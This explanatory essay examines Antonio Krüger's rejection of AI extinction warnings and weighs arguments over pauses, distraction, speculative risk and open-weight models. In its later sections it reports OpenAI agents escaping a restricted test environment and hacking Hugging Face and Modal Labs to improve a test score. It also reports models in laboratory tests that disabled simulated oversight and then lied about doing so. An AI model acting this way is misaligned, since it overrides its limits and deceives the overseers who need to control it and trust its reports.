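# Antonio Krüger's response to the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction warnings

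## What did the two 2023 appeals say, and who is Antonio Krüger?

Antonio Krüger is a German computer scientist who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In June 2023 he gave an interview that was published under the claim that AI will not wipe out humanity. Two public appeals had put that question in the news. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems (the pause letter). On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a separate non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement).

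Both appeals came within months of OpenAI releasing its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, whereas most earlier systems did only one. People worried about these models for different reasons. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the day of the extinction statement, Goudarzi (2023) separated obvious effects, such as misinformation, amplified bias and plagiarism, from "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities".

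People usually call the two kinds of worry present harms and existential risk. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause or enable, including misinformation, biased decisions, fraud and other misuse. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. One way such a catastrophe could happen is through loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. Another is through people deliberately using AI to do enormous damage.

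### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model and had been out for little more than a week. People could keep using it, and laboratories could keep training weaker models. The letter gave no measure of "more powerful", such as an amount of computing or a test score, so each laboratory would have had to decide for itself whether a planned model crossed the line. That is hard to reconcile with the signatories' other condition, that the pause be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange such a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

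During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for the design of advanced AI, and outside experts were to audit whether developers followed them. Systems that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard borrowed from criminal law that no developer of a large model could have met in 2023. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They wanted research to focus instead on improving existing systems, including their accuracy, transparency and robustness.

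The signatories' main reason was the pace of competition. They argued that laboratories had entered an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology executives should not decide how far it went. They also cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories said that point had come. They cited as precedents other technologies on which society had already "hit pause", including human cloning and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous.

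Press coverage of the letter tended to run together with talk of doomsday, but much of its text concerns nearer problems. The signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", before they came to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and to the loss of control of civilisation. Alongside the pause they wanted:

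- new regulatory authorities for AI, and a system of audits and certification
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, which help people tell real material from synthetic
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Watermarking and liability would be useful even if nobody ever built a system that could threaten humanity. The footnotes also cover both present and future concerns. They cite Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far outstrip human intelligence, and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the costs and biases of large language models. The signatories therefore did consider present harms, but their main demand can fairly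 be criticized for applying only to models that nobody had yet trained. By itself, it would have done nothing about the ones already in use.

On 29 March, Fortune (2023) reported that the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May it had 27,565. The institute's sample of about 110 of the most prominent signatories begins with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the technique behind today's large models), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. It includes at least two professors at German universities, Hector Geffner of RWTH Aachen and Rolf Harald Baayen of Tübingen, but none of the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies with most to lose from a pause. Krüger is not in the sample either, but he could still be among the more than 27,000 other signatories.

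A signature was also imperfect evidence of a person's views. In answers to questions about the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged on 31 March that not all signatories agreed with it completely. Someone had shared the embargoed text on social media, and some people had maliciously added false names before the institute tightened its checks.

### The extinction statement

The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is much shorter and asks for much less. In a single sentence, its signatories declared that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other ...". In a short preamble, the organisation referred to a "broad spectrum" of risks without naming any, and explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe ones. It wanted to open up discussion and show experts who shared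 the concern how many others did.

*Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from the German broadcaster DW, pointed out that the signatories of the extinction statement had not said what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should be responsible for doing so. They also did not ask for a pause. The two appeals made different claims, though some critics answered both with one argument. A person could sign the extinction statement and oppose the pause letter without contradiction, or think extinction very unlikely and still want the pause for the sake of jobs and elections.

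The extinction statement's brevity probably helped attract people who had not signed the pause letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio and Russell signed both appeals. LeCun, who worked at Meta, did not sign the extinction statement, and neither did Meta's leaders. Goudarzi counted more than 350 signatories on the day, a small fraction of the pause letter's total, but the Center for AI Safety had checked each one by email or personal contact.

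The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says more than the one-sentence statement, describing it as crucial to address the negative effects of AI that people around the world already feel. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and argued that industry and governments "need to also seriously confront" a possible threat to human existence. The release does not mention biased decisions, a standard example of a present harm. Hendrycks wanted the world to work on both kinds of risk at once, but he proposed only general measures: guardrails, institutions and international cooperation on the scale of the effort against nuclear war.

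Neither the statement nor the release explains how AI might kill everyone, but the center had circulated a summary of Bengio's thinking shortly before, and DW reported it. Bengio thought the main danger was a malicious person instructing a capable system to do harm. He also thought a system might misread a badly specified goal, or adopt intermediate goals that helped it finish a task but caused people too much harm. In the longer term, competition among AI systems might favour the more selfish ones, much as evolution has done with animals. Bengio's remedies included more safety research and a temporary ban on AI systems that pursue goals by acting in the real world.

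Some researchers distrusted the appeals. Bender, whose paper the pause letter cites, wrote that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract from their own practices, including data theft, heavy energy use and the spread of bias.

### The EU AI Act in spring 2023

Meanwhile, the European Union was writing a broad law on AI, the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission wanted to regulate AI systems by the risk of their use, banning some, setting strict requirements for high-risk ones, requiring transparency for limited-risk ones, and imposing little or nothing on the rest. The national governments agreed on their own version in the Council of the EU on 6 December 2022.

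That scheme suits a program that screens job applicants better than a general-purpose model, which has no single use to classify. To close this gap, two European Parliament committees adopted a draft on 11 May 2023, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, that put duties on the developers of "foundation models", the large models on which others build products. The law firm Faegre Drinker explained in *The AI Act Progresses Ahead With Approval of Key European Parliament Committees* that the draft defined these models by their training on large-scale data and their ability to do a wide range of tasks, including ones they weren't designed for. Developers would have to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and register their models in an EU database, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Makers of text generators such as GPT would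 also have to disclose that AI had produced the content and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. The committees exempted research and open-source components and added bans on predictive policing and on emotion recognition at work and in schools.

Most of this concerned present harms. The press release doesn't mention halting training or limiting model size. Altman still thought the plans went too far. DW reported that he threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe, then partly withdrew the threat.

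None of these rules was in force when the two appeals appeared. The full Parliament adopted its position in mid-June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Negotiators reached a political agreement only that December, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) timeline. Still, anyone in Germany who preferred regulating the use of AI to stopping its development could point to a bill in June, while supporters of a pause had no comparable bill.

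### Krüger and DFKI

Krüger's background is in the study of how people and computers work together. According to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), he has spent most of his career in Saarbrücken. He was born in 1967, received his doctorate in computer science from Saarland University in 1999, taught geoinformatics in Münster from 2004, and returned to Saarland as a professor in 2009. For the next nine years he also ran DFKI's Innovative Retail Laboratory. According to the German federal parliament's profile, *Prof. Dr. Antonio Krüger*, he has more than 200 publications and co-founded Eyeled, which makes mobile information systems. The science news service idw reported that DFKI's supervisory board made him chief executive in November 2019.

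DFKI's page *Antonio Krüger* lists his specialities, including intelligent user interfaces, user modelling (how a program represents what a person knows or wants) and ubiquitous computing (building computers into everyday surroundings). This work prepares him well to judge how people use AI and where it misleads them, but it is less directly relevant to whether a future model could escape human control.

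He already had policy experience, though. In 2018 the Bundestag set up an inquiry commission in which members of parliament and outside specialists studied AI together. Krüger was one of its 19 appointed experts, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Professor Antonio Krüger is appointed to the "Artificial Intelligence" Inquiry Commission*. The Bundestag's list of the commission's working groups, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, places him with the CDU/CSU, Germany's main centre-right bloc. He was later one of the 96 experts involved in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

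DFKI is a non-profit partnership between the state, universities and industry, founded in 1988, that turns research into prototypes, product functions and patents. It has no basic institutional funding and depends on the projects it wins, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The public grants in that entry add up to about €71 million for 2025, with the federal research ministry the largest source at about €25.5 million. DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025* puts the institute's total output that year at €93.8 million. Companies also provide funding, and some own shares. In an early 2023 profile, DFKI (2023) listed Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel among its shareholders, alongside German firms such as SAP, BMW and Deutsche Telekom.

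The head of such an institute has an obvious interest in AI research continuing and in industry adopting the results. It is less clear whether the shareholders would have influenced his position on extinction risk, or in which direction. Google and Microsoft stood to lose from a pause, yet the head of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer all signed the extinction statement.

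## What has Krüger said about a pause, extinction and present harms?

Krüger has publicly rejected the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. He also wants Germany and Europe to invest more in making AI safe. He discussed extinction mainly in a June 2023 interview with ComputerBase, a German technology news site, headlined *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* ("Why AI does not wipe out humanity and how open source helps").

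### The ComputerBase interview

The Saarland Informatics Campus in Saarbrücken listed the interview on 15 June, 16 days after the extinction statement. According to the campus's *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023), ComputerBase and Krüger discussed which risks "actually" exist in the age of ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney, and what kind of regulation makes sense. The word "actually" suggests a contrast between the extinction in the headline and the risks of products already in use. Fake pictures were an obvious example. On 1 April, the regional broadcaster SR had run an item on an AI-generated image of the Pope and how such images deceive people.

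The headline is categorical, but it could mean either that AI could never kill everyone or only that ChatGPT and similar systems can't. Many signatories of the extinction statement would probably have accepted the second, weaker claim, since they were mostly worried about more capable future systems. Editors usually write headlines, and the campus's summary doesn't include Krüger's reasons, so it would be unfair to hold him to the stronger claim.

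The second half of the headline is about open source, meaning software whose code anyone can inspect, change and reuse. In AI, people often use the term loosely for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Supporters of these models usually argue that outside researchers can check them for faults, and that universities and smaller companies can build on them without depending on a few American firms. Either argument could explain the headline, and the second would fit well with Krüger's later calls for European independence in AI. Open source was also a practical question for lawmakers at the time, as the European Parliament's committees had just exempted open-source components from parts of the draft AI Act.

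Neither the headline nor the summary mentions the pause letter, and Krüger doesn't discuss it in any of the statements below. His view of extinction doesn't show what he thought of a six-month pause.

Other researchers in Saarbrücken spoke about AI's dangers that spring, and their views could easily be misattributed to Krüger, the head of DFKI. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Press Review Archive* lists an SR interview with his colleague Kevin Baum on 4 April, about two weeks after the pause letter, and a newspaper article on 12 May in which "a Saarbrücken researcher" explains how dangerous AI could become. Krüger's name does not appear in any of the archive's headlines from February to mid-May.

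### His earlier views on regulation

Krüger was discussing the dangers of AI in public well before ChatGPT. In August 2019 he answered questions about cyborgs, replicants and intelligent machines at an event listed in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Künstliche Intelligenz und die Gefahr für den Menschen* (2019) ("Artificial intelligence and the danger to humans"). In Diplomatisches Magazin's *The AI companion*, an undated interview, he summed up his own department's research as work on an "AI companion" that supports people in many situations in their lives.

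He worried that Europe might go too far in regulating AI. In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krüger, the head of DFKI, gave Corinna Visser of Table.Media an interview headlined "Regulation must not stifle innovation". He thought Europe could become a worldwide pioneer with its AI law but saw room for improvement in the draft, which is well short of opposing the law. He voiced his concern about overregulation months before either appeal appeared, so it was not a reaction to them.

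### What changed after 2023

Krüger's emphasis has changed since the ComputerBase interview, but there is little sign that his position has. The best evidence of a change would be his work on the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to make it safer. The British government started it in 2023, and Bengio, who signed both appeals, leads its panel of scientists. Krüger is Germany's representative, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026).

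His role shows that he takes AI safety seriously as a subject, but not that he has come to share Bengio's view of extinction, since someone can help assess the evidence on a risk they think is small.

In January 2025, when the panel published an earlier edition, Krüger argued that German and European AI strategy must include more investment in "safety-relevant technologies", according to DFKI (2025). He wanted governments to promote innovation as a solution and "not only" try to contain risks through regulation, wording that allows for regulation alongside the investment.

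DFKI's announcement hinted at the research he might have had in mind. Researchers had found that a language model's answers to safety-critical questions could differ seriously from one language to another. For instance, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with it in another language, and a company that tested it only in English would miss the problem. A law can require the company to test for this, but someone still has to develop the tests and find a way to fix the model.

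The announcement also mentioned the need to keep AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, from doing harm. This risk is closer to the loss-of-control problem than biased answers or fake pictures are. By the 2026 edition, DFKI was reporting that agents had become more autonomous.

Krüger's institute depends on winning projects, so it would benefit from more money for safety research. The pause letter's signatories also asked for this money, so he and they agree on this point, whatever he thinks of a pause.

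In an undated quotation on his DFKI page, Krüger says "The advance of AI is unstoppable" and then turns to the challenge of "balancing innovation with responsibility". This sounds more like a rejection of the pause letter, but he was not commenting on it, and a person could support a six-month halt while expecting AI to keep advancing afterwards.

He returned to the larger question in May 2025, when BR24, the news service of Bavaria's public broadcaster, asked him whether AI was killing our future. He said no, according to Saarland University (2025), and pointed to AI's great potential for creating economic value, including in Europe. This is a weak argument against catastrophe, because a technology can be both very valuable and very dangerous. But "our future" could mean jobs and prosperity as easily as human survival, and his answer is at least relevant to jobs and prosperity. The one quoted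 sentence is also unlikely to have been his whole argument.

Much of what he has said publicly since then concerns Europe's place in the industry. That same month he spoke to the newspaper *Schwäbische* about Germany's standing in the global AI race and what Europe still lacks. Saarland University (2025) lists the interview under a title about how a European AI would make "us" technologically sovereign. He also argued in a keynote at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin that Europe had a unique opportunity to achieve sovereignty in AI.

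On a Deutsche Telekom podcast, Krüger welcomed the company's new AI computing centre in Munich as very good news for research, Germany and Europe. According to DFKI's *New AI infrastructure for industrial value creation in Germany*, he thought the extra computing power could help put the country's vast amounts of industrial data to use. Telekom is a DFKI shareholder, so he is not a disinterested observer, but his enthusiasm also fits his longstanding interest in turning AI research into products.

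None of this contradicts what he said in 2023. Interviewers asked him about competitiveness instead of extinction, which could explain much of the change in emphasis.

In July 2026, DW reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a repository of AI technology, while the company was testing their hacking abilities. OpenAI had restricted the test environment's internet access, but an agent escaped and got online anyway. This was a limited case of AI acting outside its developers' control and a long way from extinction, but it made the questions raised in 2023 more pressing because it had actually happened.

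In September, the head of Anthropic called for better control and slower development of powerful models across the industry, and the heads of other AI companies agreed. Germany's Science Media Center, which collects expert comments for journalists, published the views of nine researchers on the proposal, but Krüger was not among them. In *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) supported regulation and evaluation, and considered the risks real but hard to measure.

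## Does the case for putting present harms first hold up?

Krüger has given few public reasons for his views, so testing the case for putting present harms first means relying mostly on other people's arguments. Critics of the two appeals mainly argued that nobody could enforce a pause, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the long-term risk is speculative, and that open source makes AI safer. Krüger himself made the open-source argument, at least according to the headline of his 2023 interview, and his denial that AI will wipe out humanity comes close to calling the risk speculative. Other researchers made the arguments about enforcement and distraction, though Krüger's undated remark that AI's advance is "unstoppable" is in line with the enforcement argument.

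### Could anyone enforce a pause?

Urs Gasser, who holds a chair in technology governance at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), thought it impossible to enforce a moratorium worldwide or to put the signatories' proposed rules into practice within six months. But in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), he agreed with a large part of their case, that probably nobody knew how to train extremely powerful systems so that they would always be reliable, honest and harmless. He disagreed with them mainly about the remedy. He wanted outright bans on some uses, such as autonomous weapons, and risk management for everything else, with requirements that grow with the potential damage.

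Andreas Krause, a computer scientist who chairs the AI Center at ETH Zurich, also worried about a pause's side effects. In ETH News' *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*, he predicted that companies would keep training in secret because so much money and strategic advantage were at stake. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn what data a model was trained on and what biases it had, so a pause could make a present harm worse. But Krause already saw signs of this secrecy without a moratorium.

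High costs also make secret training harder. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which Krüger contributed, so inspectors would have had only a small number of companies to watch. Having few companies to watch doesn't help much if a government wants its own companies to continue.

Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, signed the pause letter. He explained in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that he wanted to use the six-month pause to find the weaknesses of current systems and work out which rules would reduce the risks. He would have liked a longer one but thought it unrealistic, and he cared most that the letter had started a public debate. He also disliked that Microsoft and Google led the field almost alone. Most of these reasons hold even if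 no laboratory ever pauses, and they are largely about systems that people were already using.

Hoos later went much further. At Science Media Center Germany's December 2023 press briefing, *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?*, he argued that governments should ban research aimed at creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. He thought that AGI was still a long way off, but also that society was nowhere near ready to handle it responsibly.

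OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a leading laboratory can stop and restart without collapsing. After its agents broke into outside companies' systems in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

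Making everyone stop is much harder. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI's managers know what their company is training and can order staff to stop. A regulator would need to know what every competitor is training, including those abroad, and have the authority to stop them.

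Governments do have some power over AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. But these were American rules applied to American companies, and they restricted access to finished models, whereas the pause letter's signatories wanted to stop training.

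On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It initially had 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and acknowledged that the world lacked such tools. Gasser had said something similar three years earlier, but he took the lack of tools as a reason to do something else rather than to start building them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the companies' problem in its title. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind.

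In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave some of the detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Evaluators on site would make secret training harder, which partly answers Krause's objection, but a country can only send them to laboratories it has power over.

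Gasser and Krause were right about the pause letter as written, since it gave laboratories six months to agree on something nobody could check. Their objection is weaker against a slower scheme with inspectors and legal powers. It also has no bearing on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, since a pause could be impractical either way.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gasser accused the signatories of distracting from the misinformation and bias that ChatGPT was already spreading, and from existing ways to deal with them, such as a 70-page guideline on bias from the American standards agency NIST. Krause was annoyed that people lumped misinformation together with the "science fiction" of machines taking over the world. Jessica Heesen, a media ethicist at the University of Tübingen, suspected a commercial motive. At the December 2023 briefing, she described OpenAI's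 talk of alignment, meaning work to make AI behave as people intend, as almost a marketing device. In her account, the company imagines a malicious superintelligence and supplies the tools to fight it, while who gains and who loses from today's products is left undiscussed.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke this accusation into separate claims about investment, executives' influence, corporate messaging and legislation, and found little evidence for any of them. ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. On legislation, they noted that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of the seven authors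 works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they aren't neutral. But the Californian example is hard to dispute, and the European Parliament likewise adopted its version of the AI Act, which is mostly about present harms, two weeks after the extinction statement.

The best direct test comes from two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines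 in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The alarming headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

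One result points the other way. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After statistical adjustment, this drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). The third and largest study found no such drop, so the second result may well have been due to chance, but the paper's title slightly overstates what its data show.

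The experiments don't show whether extinction talk distracts institutions. Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five headlines and answer questions. They didn't study legislators, funders or editors, or the effect of reading such headlines for years. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited sitting days and a research ministry has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about funding and regulatory attention, and cites research by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

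The distraction argument is therefore weak as a claim about the public and unproven as a claim about governments. Even if talking about extinction does distract people from present harms, the danger could still be real.

### Is the long-term risk too speculative?

Experts' estimates of extinction risk do vary widely. In Handelsblatt (2026), Stuart Russell, who signed both appeals, cited an estimate of 5 to 50 percent from Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's chief executive. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent thought the biggest risk was that people ruled out catastrophe, while another insisted that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI.

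Experts don't divide neatly into two camps either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. Centralisation of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation and influence with 22.1%.

The International AI Safety Report has much firmer evidence on present harms than on loss of control. Criminals use cloned voices to trick people into transferring money, and in one study listeners mistook the clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. In another study, AI models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Still, nobody has good figures on how common or severe most of these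 harms are, partly because victims are often too embarrassed to come forward.

The report's contributors found no comparable record for loss of control, and they disagreed about how likely it was. For it to happen, they wrote, an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. They judged that current systems weren't capable enough, but in laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about having done so. The length of tasks that agents could handle on their own had also been doubling about every seven months.

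Their evidence ends before December 2025, and some of the behaviour has since occurred outside the laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which a model acted against a real software project.

These incidents are good evidence that AI systems can misbehave outside a sealed test and that developers' precautions can fail. They're much weaker evidence about extinction, because people noticed and stopped the systems, which they couldn't readily do after a real loss of control. To go from hacking a company to causing human extinction, a system would have to keep going for a long time against people trying to stop it, and would need some way to kill them. The incidents make the early steps more believable,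 but the later ones are as uncertain as before.

People often doubt the later steps because they expect someone to intervene in time. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose advice on a doomsday computer is simply not to build one. But this is in tension with the argument that nobody can enforce a pause. If companies and governments can't stop a training run when they want to, it is hard to be confident that they would stop in time when it mattered.

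In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) gives the best reply to the complaint about speculation. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers thought the real figure was nearer 1 in 100. Neither group had data from thousands of launches. Decisions about new technology often have to use rough estimates like these, and people who want to dismiss a very large risk need to be very sure they are right.

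A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows both how strong this reply is and where it runs out. Suppose that AI misuse will certainly kill 100,000 people over the coming decades, and that there is also some probability that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. Multiplying the probability by the deaths gives the expected loss:

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction | Certain deaths from misuse |
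|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 80,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 100,000 |

Misuse and extinction are equally large harms if the chance of extinction is 1 in 80,000, and extinction is the bigger problem if the chance is higher. Nobody can measure whether it is higher, because human extinction has no precedent from which to calculate a rate.

Even if extinction were likely, the best use of money would also depend on how well safety work would succeed, which nobody can measure either. Suppose one programme would prevent half the deaths from misuse, and another, at the same cost, would reduce the probability of extinction by only a thousandth of its value. The break-even probability of extinction then rises to 1 in 160. The extinction programme would still be the better buy at Shear's lowest estimate, 5 percent, but not at 1 in 1,000.

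Price considers the objection that this kind of reasoning could forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a large enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. They are, but they are also the guesses that the sceptics reject. The speculative nature of the risk is a good reason to distrust any exact probability, including zero, so it can't justify a headline that rules extinction out.

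### Does open source make AI safer?

The case for open source is strongest on present harms. Supporters usually cite outside scrutiny and independence. Hospitals can also run an open-weight model on their own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere, and developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Hoos wanted publicly developed language models partly so that smaller companies wouldn't have to buy from large American ones.

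The scrutiny is limited, however, because most developers of these models don't release the training code and data, according to the International AI Safety Report. Researchers can see how a model behaves but can't check what it learned from, which was the information Krause feared losing.

The drawback is misuse. Anyone with the weights can retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor what it does on a private computer. Developers also can't recall a model once people have copied it, which helps criminals as much as it helps companies that don't want to depend on a supplier's goodwill.

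One response is to remove dangerous material before training. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, and it published the weights on 4 November. The Next Web reported that removing cyberattack material had cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The filtered model still far outscored its predecessor, which had scored 33%, presumably because much of hacking is ordinary skill with software. People who download the weights can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

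Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. If the gap stays that small, a company that restricts a dangerous model gives others a few months to prepare, unless developers of open-weight models also restrict theirs.

Few people in this dispute openly ask for a ban. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as warning that such models could be used in cyberattacks and biological attacks, while insisting that it had "never advocated for a ban" on them. A more practical approach is to ask how much each release adds to what criminals can already do. But the International AI Safety Report points out that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

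Open source probably did help on balance in June 2023, when open-weight models were too weak to do much damage that people couldn't do without them. That is harder to claim for a model that scores 81% on a hacking test. Open source was also never a strong answer to the risk of extinction, because although wider scrutiny might reveal a dangerous tendency sooner, open weights would make it impossible to switch off every copy.

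### Do the two concerns compete?

Many practical measures address both present harms and extinction risks. Gasser rejected the pause letter but wanted independent audits, which its signatories had also asked for. If companies have to report incidents, a report about an agent that escaped its test environment helps other companies fix their security now and helps researchers judge how close loss of control might be. Present harms can also contribute to larger ones. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing systems could make other existential risks worse, even without superintelligence.

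Liability fits less well. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to prevent fraud or a faulty diagnosis, but nobody could sue after an extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company before it had paid its victims. Liability would help prevent extinction mainly by making companies more careful about the smaller accidents that might come first.

Work on present harms and work on future risks also overlap less in the details. An audit that checks whether hiring software discriminates against women doesn't show whether an agent would resist being shut down, and the two questions need different tests and experts. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject the distraction argument, accept that there may be some such trade-offs. A government can set up one authority to handle both, but it must still decide how many people to hire for each.
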